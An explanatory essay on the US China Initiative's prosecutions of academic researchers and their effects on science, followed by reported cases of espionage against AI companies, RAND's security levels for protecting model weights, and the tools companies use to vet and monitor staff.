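Professors seldom hold trade secrets, because they publish what they find. But many had a second post, a grant or a summer job in China, often with their university's encouragement. Applications for federal research money ask about outside positions and funding, and a scientist who leaves one out may have made a false statement. If the scientist applied online, prosecutors can also charge wire fraud. They could show the omission by comparing the form with a Chinese university's web page, without showing that any secret had left the country. They still had to prove that the scientist meant to deceive and that the omission mattered to the funder, and several cases failed on those points.

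The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, looked for the same omissions. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the resulting inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases had a link to China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). Some scientists lost grants or jobs, but few faced a criminal investigation.

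Prosecutors also shifted toward cases about disclosure by researchers. The China Initiative had no such cases in 2018, but they made up 16 of its 31 new cases in 2020, according to a database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2021.

### What the database counted

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so reporters at MIT Technology Review had to compile their own list. They started with the department's press releases and compared them with court records, but the two did not always match, as they explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). They then added cases that officials had acknowledged as part of the initiative but left off its web page.

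They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Of the 148 individuals, 130 (nearly 90%) were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases, a quarter of the total, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. That law also covers ordinary trade secret theft, so even fewer cases included a charge of economic espionage itself. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

A department spokesman replied that since November 2018 the department had brought or resolved nine economic espionage prosecutions and seven trade secret cases linked to China, along with 12 matters involving fraud against universities or grant-making bodies. He added that the department took concerns about discrimination seriously. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its web page, including some whose cases had collapsed, and described the change as an update.

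The conviction rate makes the program look worse than it was, because some defendants were hackers or officials in China who will probably never be tried in the United States, and other cases were still pending. The share of defendants with Chinese heritage does not prove bias, since a program about China will mostly charge people with ties to China. A better test would be whether prosecutors also charged scientists who hid, for example, French or Israeli funding, but a database of China cases does not include that information. The concentration on defendants of Chinese descent also predates the program. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study that classified defendants by their names, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52% after that.

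The academic cases are harder to defend. Elizabeth Rowe, a law professor at the University of Virginia, found that prosecutors had not charged any of the professors with economic espionage, even though people called them spies. She also wrote that almost all of them had been convicted of some crime, which is hard to reconcile with the record. By September 2021, the Los Angeles Times had counted seven failed prosecutions of researchers (*Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*, 2021). In five of them, prosecutors had accused visiting scientists of hiding military ties on their visa forms, then dropped the charges over two days in July. FBI analysts had doubted whether the form's question about military service was clear enough.

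### Two professors and an intelligence officer

On January 14, 2021, agents arrested Gang Chen, a naturalized American born in China and a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return, according to the National Association of Scholars. At a press conference, the US attorney suggested that the case was partly about loyalty to China. MIT closed Chen's laboratory and his research group dispersed.

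The fraud charge depended on Chinese affiliations that Chen had left out of a grant application to the Energy Department. But department officials told prosecutors that the application had not required him to list those affiliations and the department would have funded him anyway. Prosecutors dropped the whole case in January 2022. Chen said his family had gone through "a living hell" for 371 days, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2024), an advocacy group that scholars set up in response to his arrest.

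Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian engineer at the University of Tennessee, first heard from the FBI in 2018. The agent had started the case with an internet search and a rough translation of a Chinese document. Agents watched Hu and his son for almost two years and asked Hu to spy for the United States, but he declined. They found no espionage. Congress bars NASA from funding work with Chinese universities, and prosecutors then charged Hu with hiding a part-time job at a Beijing university from the agency. At the trial in June 2021, the agent admitted using false information against Hu, and the jury could not reach a verdict. The government sought a retrial, but the judge acquitted Hu in September, ruling that NASA had received the research it paid for and that no rational jury could find that Hu had schemed to defraud it.

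The case against Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited aviation engineers, began with an attempt to get GE Aviation's fan blade technology. In 2017 a GE Aviation engineer from Ohio gave a talk at a university in Nanjing at the invitation of people working with Xu. GE and the FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to keep corresponding under the FBI's direction. Xu asked for technical details of the fan blades and a list of the files on the engineer's laptop. Investigators already had these requests in writing when Xu traveled to Belgium for a meeting and police arrested him there. The Justice Department's announcement of his conviction in November 2021, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, identifies him as a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security. President Biden released him three years later in a prisoner exchange.

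Agents knew which secret Xu wanted and which government he worked for before they arrested anyone, whereas they started with a suspicion about Hu and kept looking until they found something to charge. Xu's case is one of the initiative's best-known successes, but it did not depend on the initiative, because he was arrested seven months before Sessions announced it.

Some grant cases held up in court. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about his Chinese ties and hiding income from a university in Wuhan. His contract was worth up to $50,000 a month, too much for the omission to be a paperwork error. He spent two days in jail, and in 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. His offense was dishonesty about money rather than espionage. CSET's *DOJ’s China Initiative under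 scrutiny as cases fall apart* quotes Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, who argued that putting such cases "under a broader espionage umbrella" did more harm than good.

### The decision to end it

Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in November 2021, ended the program on February 23, 2022, after a review of about three months. In the speech announcing the decision, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that "genuine national security concerns" had motivated the department, and he did not accept that bias had driven the prosecutions. But he said that grouping the cases under China's name had encouraged a belief that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to that country. He thought the resulting loss of trust could damage security, because China's government targets people in the same communities.

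A strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea replaced the program. Prosecutors would keep pursuing espionage and trade secret theft. In academic cases, lawyers in Washington would supervise local prosecutors and consider whether the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether the case had a real link to national or economic security. They could choose civil or administrative penalties instead of prosecution. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges.

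These tests would probably have stopped the cases against Chen and Hu, but they did not stop the one against Franklin Tao. Prosecutors had charged Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2019 with hiding a post in China. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court threw out the last in 2024 because his false statement could not have affected any funding decision.

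Congress clarified the rules in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which barred members of "malign" foreign talent recruitment programs from federal research awards. Scientists can now find out in advance which contracts would make them ineligible for a grant. The NIH took longer to acknowledge the effects of its own inquiries. *Pandora's Box* quotes the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, as conceding in 2024 that government actions had "the unintended consequences of creating a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

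### Fear, departures and lost output

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023. The paper reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those who wanted to avoid applying said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which points fairly directly to the grant prosecutions.

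The Asian American Scholar Forum distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations. People who felt harmed by the program were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues warn that both problems would exaggerate the harm. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian violence. Still, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

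Xie and colleagues also tracked departures through the addresses on scientific papers. They looked for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later listed only a foreign one. The published article counted 19,955 such departures from 2010 to 2021, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain?*. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, with a 75% increase after 2018. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

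Critics of the program often quote the 75% figure, but it comes from comparing the years before and after 2018 without a control group. China was spending heavily to attract these scientists long before Sessions acted. In an earlier version of the article, yearly moves to China alone rose from 715 in 2015 to 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, which is growth of 49% in the three years before the program and 40% in the three years after it began. The published total for all destinations, however, grew faster after 2018, and pandemic travel limits may have kept some people from leaving sooner. The program probably pushed out some of the 2,621 scientists, but the number is unknown.

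Among the AI researchers who left, Song-Chun Zhu stands out. He directed a computer vision center at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China, where he now leads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article on Chinese social media jokingly thanked Donald Trump for sending him home, but Chinese institutions also had a great deal to offer him.

Later studies use comparison groups. Jia and colleagues compared about 35,000 life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China with about 78,000 who had collaborated only with researchers in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group published 2.1% fewer papers than expected, and citations of their work fell by about 10%. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues attribute it to the NIH inquiries, but the Justice Department's program began only weeks later,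 and publication records cannot separate their effects.

The effect on funding was larger. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, made a similar comparison across science and engineering and found that scientists with earlier Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than matched colleagues. Agencies may have rejected them more often, or they may have stopped applying, as many in the survey said they wanted to. Some protected their funding by changing research topic, but this did not help scientists of Asian descent, junior researchers, or people in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. The study measures the effect of the whole deterioration in US-China relations after 2018, including the trade war.

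Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive, and that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs. Many of these changes began around 2016, two years before the initiative, so it cannot have started them. The changes also affected people whom prosecutors were unlikely to suspect, including scientists with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese given names, many of them probably born in America. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility had a larger effect than any formal policy. The initiative's televised arrests of professors surely added to that hostility.

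Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the program also cut yearly citations by 6% for researchers in China who had worked with Americans, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. But in *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions*, Geng, Wu and Chen (2025) found that collaboration within China and with non-Western countries grew rapidly after 2018. If the aim was to slow Chinese science as a whole, the program didn't achieve much.

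### Attempts to revive it

House Republicans soon tried to revive the program through a spending bill, as Feng (2024) reported for NPR in January 2024. That September, the House voted 237–180 for a separate bill to create a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Initiative" in the Justice Department. The Senate did not take it up.

Some lawyers think the second Trump administration revived the program without the name. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Most of the investigations he described had not led to charges. Zhang (2026), in *重启“中国行动计划”？*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Fisher as saying that the government now relies more on civil suits,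 visa revocations and questioning at the border, which are quieter and work better.

Zhang's examples of recent prosecutions concern biological samples. Agents arrested a Chinese researcher from Indiana University at a Chicago airport for allegedly smuggling plasmid DNA from *E. coli*, and FBI director Kash Patel linked the case to threats to the economy and the food supply. In a Michigan case, a prosecutor admitted in court that he had no evidence of malice. Zhang calls the Indiana material routine and harmless. It may well be, but bringing undeclared biological samples into the country can still be a crime.

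Fisher is not neutral, but the change he describes matters if he is right. Hu could clear his name because a judge had to examine the evidence against him. A postdoctoral researcher who loses her visa usually has to leave without seeing the evidence or getting a trial.

### Visas and laboratory access

In May 2020, while the initiative was still running, President Trump imposed the first broad visa limit. It barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in about three months. It never published a list of the institutions, so applicants could not be sure whether the ban covered their old university. President Biden kept the rule.

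In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later, President Trump said the country would accept 600,000 Chinese students, roughly twice the number then enrolled. These conflicting statements would have made it hard for a Chinese student admitted to a machine learning program that summer to tell whether the government wanted her to come. *Student hostages in culture war* describes two measures that year that applied more widely, a pause in new visa interviews and then systematic screening of applicants' social media.

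In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese citizens, even those with valid visas, from its buildings and computer networks. In June 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the energy secretary to restrict access to the national laboratories, where Chinese citizens had made more than 5,000 visits in fiscal 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). Their bill, the GATE Act, would limit access for people from hostile countries. Such rules are blunt, but scientists at least know where they may not go. The rules make most sense for rooms and networks that hold sensitive work, and much less for a public lecture on the same site.

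### Secrets saved and talent lost

Defenders of the program are right about the threat. In January 2022, weeks before Olsen ended the program, FBI director Christopher Wray said that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and that agents opened a new case about every 12 hours (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). House members were still citing that rate in July 2026, so their figure may have been out of date. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" of hacking, insider theft and misused collaboration. FDD (2026), a think tank that favors a hard line on Beijing, called for more prosecutions like Linwei Ding's after his conviction, but before the judge overturned part of it.

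It is less clear that ending the program made spying easier. Olsen took no investigative power away from the FBI, although RealClearPolicy's *Espionage, Theft, and China's Tech War against US* (2022) argued that the closure made espionage harder to detect. Prosecutors charged Ding two years later without the initiative. The recent cuts to FBI counterintelligence squads have probably helped foreign spies more than the end of the program did. Defenders of the grant cases can fairly claim one benefit, which is that scientists and universities took disclosure much more seriously after the arrests. But clear rules and the threat of losing a grant could have achieved much of that without arrests.

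The day after Olsen's speech, H. Holden Thorp, the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that there was little evidence the program had found enough illegal activity to justify "the heartache and expense". A stronger criticism, that the harm from losing talent outweighed the benefit of protecting secrets, is impossible to prove for the program as a whole, because nobody can count the thefts it deterred and much of the talent was leaving anyway.

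The claim is easier to judge for the grant cases alone. Prosecutors in those cases mostly did not allege that a secret had been stolen, so there was little security benefit to weigh against the loss of scientists who left, changed subject or stopped applying for grants. Students from China earned about 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and most such graduates have stayed to work. AI companies hire from that group, and even slight pressure to leave or not to come could deprive them of enough good engineers to outweigh the benefit of a few grant fraud convictions.

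Weinstein's advice to separate research integrity from espionage is sensible. Universities and funding agencies can handle incomplete forms, while prosecutors concentrate on people who steal things or lie about large payments. Olsen's 2022 rules came close to that division, but they were department policy, so a later attorney general can drop them without asking Congress.

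## Spying on AI companies since 2023

The China Initiative ended in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot's success made AI companies much more attractive to foreign intelligence services, and prosecutors, company officials and journalists have since described many attempts to spy on them. The evidence ranges from security camera footage filed in court to a single anonymous person's account. Of the cases described here, only the one against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, has produced a verdict.

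### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025, had no authority to attend meetings there, but cameras had recorded him near the room on several earlier dates. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

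Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty. Investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer. They also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

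Much of the argument in court has been about his ties to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture there, and that he replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. The day after his arrest, his wife and young son left the country on tickets a Saudi military official had bought, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

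These facts suggest that people in the Saudi government care what happens to Alfozan. But prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, economic espionage or even trade secret theft, and they have not said why he wanted the recordings. His lawyers say the family booked its own flights to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. He has lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. A prince who wants to hire an engineer might help the engineer's family without having asked him to bug anything.

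Alex Tse, the magistrate judge who had first ordered Alfozan held, released him on a $1 million bond in late November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his Saudi contacts gave him a reason to flee, and a hearing followed on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

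The officials who announced the arrest sounded much more certain than the charge justified. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", though prosecutors need not prove a foreign threat to convict Alfozan on the count against him. The evidence was much stronger in an earlier Saudi case. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent after prosecutors showed that he had looked up information on the kingdom's critics and taken money and a luxury watch. Prosecutors have not described any payment or instruction of that kind to Alfozan. Charging him with eavesdropping was still sensible, because it spares prosecutors from having to prove whom he meant to benefit. Ding's espionage convictions failed because prosecutors could not prove that.

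The case against Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of following Palantir employees, is also unproven so far. Some alleged thefts have no foreign element. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

### What companies and agencies have reported

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work, and copied details of the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but they did not tell the FBI or the public. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and he had taken no customer data. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but a company cannot easily confirm on its own that a hacker has no link to an intelligence service.

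OpenAI was more open about a later attempt. In October 2024 it reported that a suspected Chinese group known as SweetSpecter had sent malware to its employees in emails that looked like a ChatGPT user's request for help. The company said its security systems had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes. The hackers had also been using ChatGPT for their own research, and OpenAI closed their accounts.

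The nearest thing to official statistics is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's count of foreign attempts on cleared contractors and universities. The agency identified roughly 2,900 attempts for fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 the year before, IANS reported. Over the same period, the suspicious-contact reports it received fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, so it identified about one attempt for every eight reports, compared with one for every 12 a year earlier. Foreign services may have become more active, but contractors may also have stopped reporting trivial contacts, or analysts may have applied a different standard.

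The count leaves out companies without classified work, which have no duty to report suspicious contacts. Some large AI developers hold classified contracts, but the agency may still never hear about an approach to someone there who works only on a commercial chatbot.

### Testimony about Nvidia and about China

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, admitted in November 2026 to an extramarital affair with Alice Huang. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. The agencies disagree about whether she was a trained operative or an ordinary citizen whom the state had co-opted, according to a CNN report summarised in The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026).

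Three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, a phrase that leaves open whether they had seen any evidence beyond the news reports. Jensen Huang then told House committee leaders in writing that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated".

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also said he had no evidence that Alice Huang was a spy involved in the smuggling, though Nvidia's top lawyer had contradicted some of his account, according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026).

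His testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong reasons to deny it. It is much weaker evidence about whether Alice Huang was a spy, because someone deceived by a spy would also say he saw no sign of spying. The phone and laptop she had been able to reach might provide better evidence. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked whether investigators could examine them, he said he had returned them to Nvidia and would "love to cooperate". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his failure to disclose the relationship. Those are fair questions for a company whose products are under export control, even if Alice Huang never worked for an intelligence service.

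Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They may know of classified cases, so their judgment deserves some weight, but the public cannot check it. Feith's testimony to the same committee that year drew on how openly AI companies work, which outsiders can assess. That openness is a strong argument that a spy could get in, but it does not establish how often this has happened.

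### The New York Times investigation

A New York Times investigation published on December 2, 2026, found that spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to IANS. The spies came from China, Russia and Persian Gulf states, and some worked for corporate competitors. The reporters read court files and interviewed more than 20 people, including former investigators, security specialists and staff at the companies.

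Its best-supported account of an approach is probably that of a Google engineer whom a woman befriended at a New York gym. He spoke anonymously, but a second person confirmed his story. One security employee estimated that suspected honey traps at Google, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get secrets, had nearly doubled. That could mean a rise from five cases to ten or from 50 to 100. Reports may also have risen because employees who had just been warned about honey traps were quicker to report strangers who flirted with them.

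The companies take the risk seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to staff in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. OpenAI's counterintelligence training covers honey traps, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. This is a poor idea, since it would deny those men professional opportunities and do nothing about approaches to women or married men.

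### Who gets caught and who gains from alarm

Most of the spies in these accounts made mistakes. Ding uploaded files to an account in his own name, and whoever bugged OpenAI left the recorder where someone could find it. A hacker who copied a training method without triggering an alarm, or an engineer who memorized it and described it to someone else, would not appear in any court record. Like the spying that Venona exposed, a theft from 2024 might not become public until years later, if it ever does.

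Investigators also find more spies where they look harder. Chinese and Saudi names appear in the record partly because of what those governments do and partly because of which employees' travel and friendships attract attention. France and Israel have also spied in Silicon Valley, according to *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026). An engineer with a cousin in the French government would probably arouse less suspicion than one with a cousin in the Chinese government.

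Many people who describe the threat benefit when others fear it. The chief executive of Strider, which sells companies intelligence about this danger, told the Financial Times in an interview Constantin cites that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The FBI can use the threat to ask for agents, former officials can use it to find consulting work, and AI companies can use it to ask for government help against Chinese competitors. These interests don't make their claims false, and some of these people know more about the subject than anyone else.

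Companies and officials also have strong reasons to keep quiet about suspected espionage. Former FBI officials told Dorfman and Cadell that both had sometimes played down or suppressed cases to protect business interests. Dorfman and Cadell also cite a New York Times report that President Trump withheld information for a year about Jensen Huang's relationship because he feared damaging Nvidia. The public record therefore exaggerates some cases and omits others, so it cannot show whether there have been more or fewer attempts than people in the industry suppose.

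### RAND's five security levels

Because incidents are a poor guide, security specialists often ask what attacks a company's defenses could withstand. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five grades of attacker, each matched to a security level that would probably stop it.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
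|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million, or a weaker attacker who already has access |
| 4 | A leading state hacking group on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million, with help from their state |
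| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

A company moves up the scale by making the weights harder to access and copy. It can keep every copy on a few closely watched systems, let fewer people use them, and require two employees to approve sensitive access. It can also limit how fast data leaves its network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Level 5 would require much stricter isolation and new hardware, and RAND judged that no company could reach it yet without help from the government's security agencies.

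The levels are estimates that RAND based on expert interviews and known attacks. Nobody has tested a level 4 company by having 100 people attack it for a year. The scale is still useful because a company that uses it has to say which attackers it expects to stop, not just that it takes security seriously.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, listing 44 attack vectors. Many of the best defenses for weights do little to protect these insights. A ten-page description of a training method passes through a one-megabyte connection in about a second, and an engineer who remembers the method can take it without using a connection. A company could therefore protect its weights at level 3 and still lose its best training idea to an amateur who tells a former employee a plausible story.

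### Warnings from 2024

Two warnings made the security of AI companies a political subject in 2024. In March, Gladstone AI, a small company that trains and advises government officials, published a report commissioned by the State Department. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of the leading AI companies. Many of the technical staff it spoke to thought privately that their employers' security could not resist a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Their views were valuable evidence because they knew the systems, but readers could not tell who they were or how well they understood security. The report also carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views.

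In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay. He wrote that the leading AI companies treated security as an afterthought and were close to handing China the secrets of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He had sent OpenAI's board a memo about security after the 2023 breach. The company had fired him in April 2024, and he said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

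Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the governments and companies involved can say whether he was right. Ding's theft does not confirm the prediction, because he took the files before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared and they concerned hardware and data center software rather than a breakthrough in training. China's AI companies have also published original research, so their progress does not prove theft. Aschenbrenner's description of the companies in 2024 was more useful than his prediction, because other insiders had told Gladstone much the same thing.

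### What the companies say they can stop

The companies have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a stricter security standard to its most capable model. It has more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the model's weights. The controls are meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees from stealing the weights. They are not meant to stop a state that singles out the company, for example by recruiting an insider, or what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. This puts the company near RAND's level 3 against outsiders but below it against some of its own staff.

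Other companies have stated similar ambitions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help to cyberattackers, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. These are recommendations for models that reach those abilities, not a certification of Google's current defenses. xAI said in 2025 that it could protect its critical model information from a "motivated non-state actor". OpenAI publishes a list of its security controls but does not rate them on RAND's scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European code of practice that commits companies to protecting their most capable models against insiders and against outsiders who do not work for a state.

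Together, these commitments come to roughly level 3, and the companies mostly judge for themselves whether they meet them. Even routine operations by China's and Russia's intelligence services belong at level 4. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that level 5 was "currently not possible". So the leading companies do not claim to be safe from a determined foreign state, and their candor about this is more informative than most of the spy stories. Spending more on servers and encryption can close part of the gap, but it will do little to stop an engineer who is authorized to open the files and has agreed to copy them for someone else.

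## Vetting and monitoring the staff of AI companies

Some engineers at an AI company need access to its most valuable files to do their jobs. The company can limit how many people have this access, check their backgrounds and monitor what they do. These measures affect all staff, very few of whom are spies.

### From locked folders to security clearances

The table lists the main tools, starting with the least intrusive.

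| Tool | How it works | Status at AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmented access | Staff can open only the files, rooms and systems that their work requires | In use at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |
| Logging | Systems record who opened, copied or sent each file | In use; Google's logs revealed Linwei Ding's uploads |
| Background checks | The company confirms an applicant's identity, past jobs and criminal record | In use; Anthropic calls its vetting strict |
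| Continuous monitoring | Software and analysts look for unusual behavior among current staff | In use at Anthropic |
| Travel and contact reporting | Staff report foreign trips and approaches by strangers | A duty for people with clearances; several companies have issued advice to other staff |
| Government vetting | An agency checks names against intelligence that the company cannot see | Offered to willing companies under NSPM-11 |
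| Security clearance | Federal investigators examine a person's finances, relationships and foreign ties | Required for classified work; proposed for staff on high-risk models |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main way to protect training methods. With each compartment, fewer laptops hold a secret and fewer people know all of it. Compartments also intrude little on privacy, since the company needs to know only what someone is working on. But they stop colleagues from solving problems together, which is why Oppenheimer had them relaxed at Los Alamos.

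Logs are easy to keep, but they help only if somebody reads them. Ding had been uploading files for more than a year before Google searched its logs for the uploads. Logs are also more useful in combination. A program that compared badge swipes with the places employees logged in from might have detected that someone else was using Ding's badge while he was in China.

Background checks mostly catch people who lie on their applications. Anthropic requires a government identification number from the people it hires so it can confirm who they are, which is sensible because it expects applicants with false identities. But a check at hiring cannot show whether a foreign service will recruit an engineer three years later.

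Continuous monitoring software learns what each employee normally does, then alerts an analyst when someone downloads far more than usual or opens files from an unrelated project. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, Constantin reported, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. US law gives employers a lot of freedom to monitor company laptops and accounts, but much less to search an employee's own phone.

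Travel and contact reporting extends into private life. People with clearances must report foreign trips and continuing relationships with foreigners. Under a similar rule at an AI company, a researcher whose parents live in Istanbul would have to tell her employer about every family visit. The company could then lend her a clean laptop for the trip and warn her about approaches she might receive.

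Government agencies may know that an applicant's last employer was a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no private background check would find. Feith therefore wants agencies to help companies with vetting. But the company could not check the agency's answer, and a rejected applicant might never learn that an agency was involved, even if it had confused her with someone else.

Security clearances are the most intrusive tool. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposed requiring them, along with continuous security training, for people who work on high-risk models, while leaving low-risk models unregulated. Arnold, a political scientist, made this proposal despite having written at length about the harms of government secrecy. But the US government generally grants clearances only to citizens, so the rule would remove many of the best researchers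 from the most important projects. Clearances also did not stop Aldrich Ames or Robert Hanssen from spying.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could set up formal insider-threat programs now with little change to how they operate. Of the levels of protection the researchers describe, only the two highest include government-standard vetting and travel restrictions.

### What a flag is worth

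Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, ten of whom are spies. Its screening program flags eight of the spies and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. Of the roughly 108 people flagged, about 93% would be innocent.

This happens because spies are rare. If the company had only one spy, the program would flag about 125 innocent people for every spy the company could expect it to catch.

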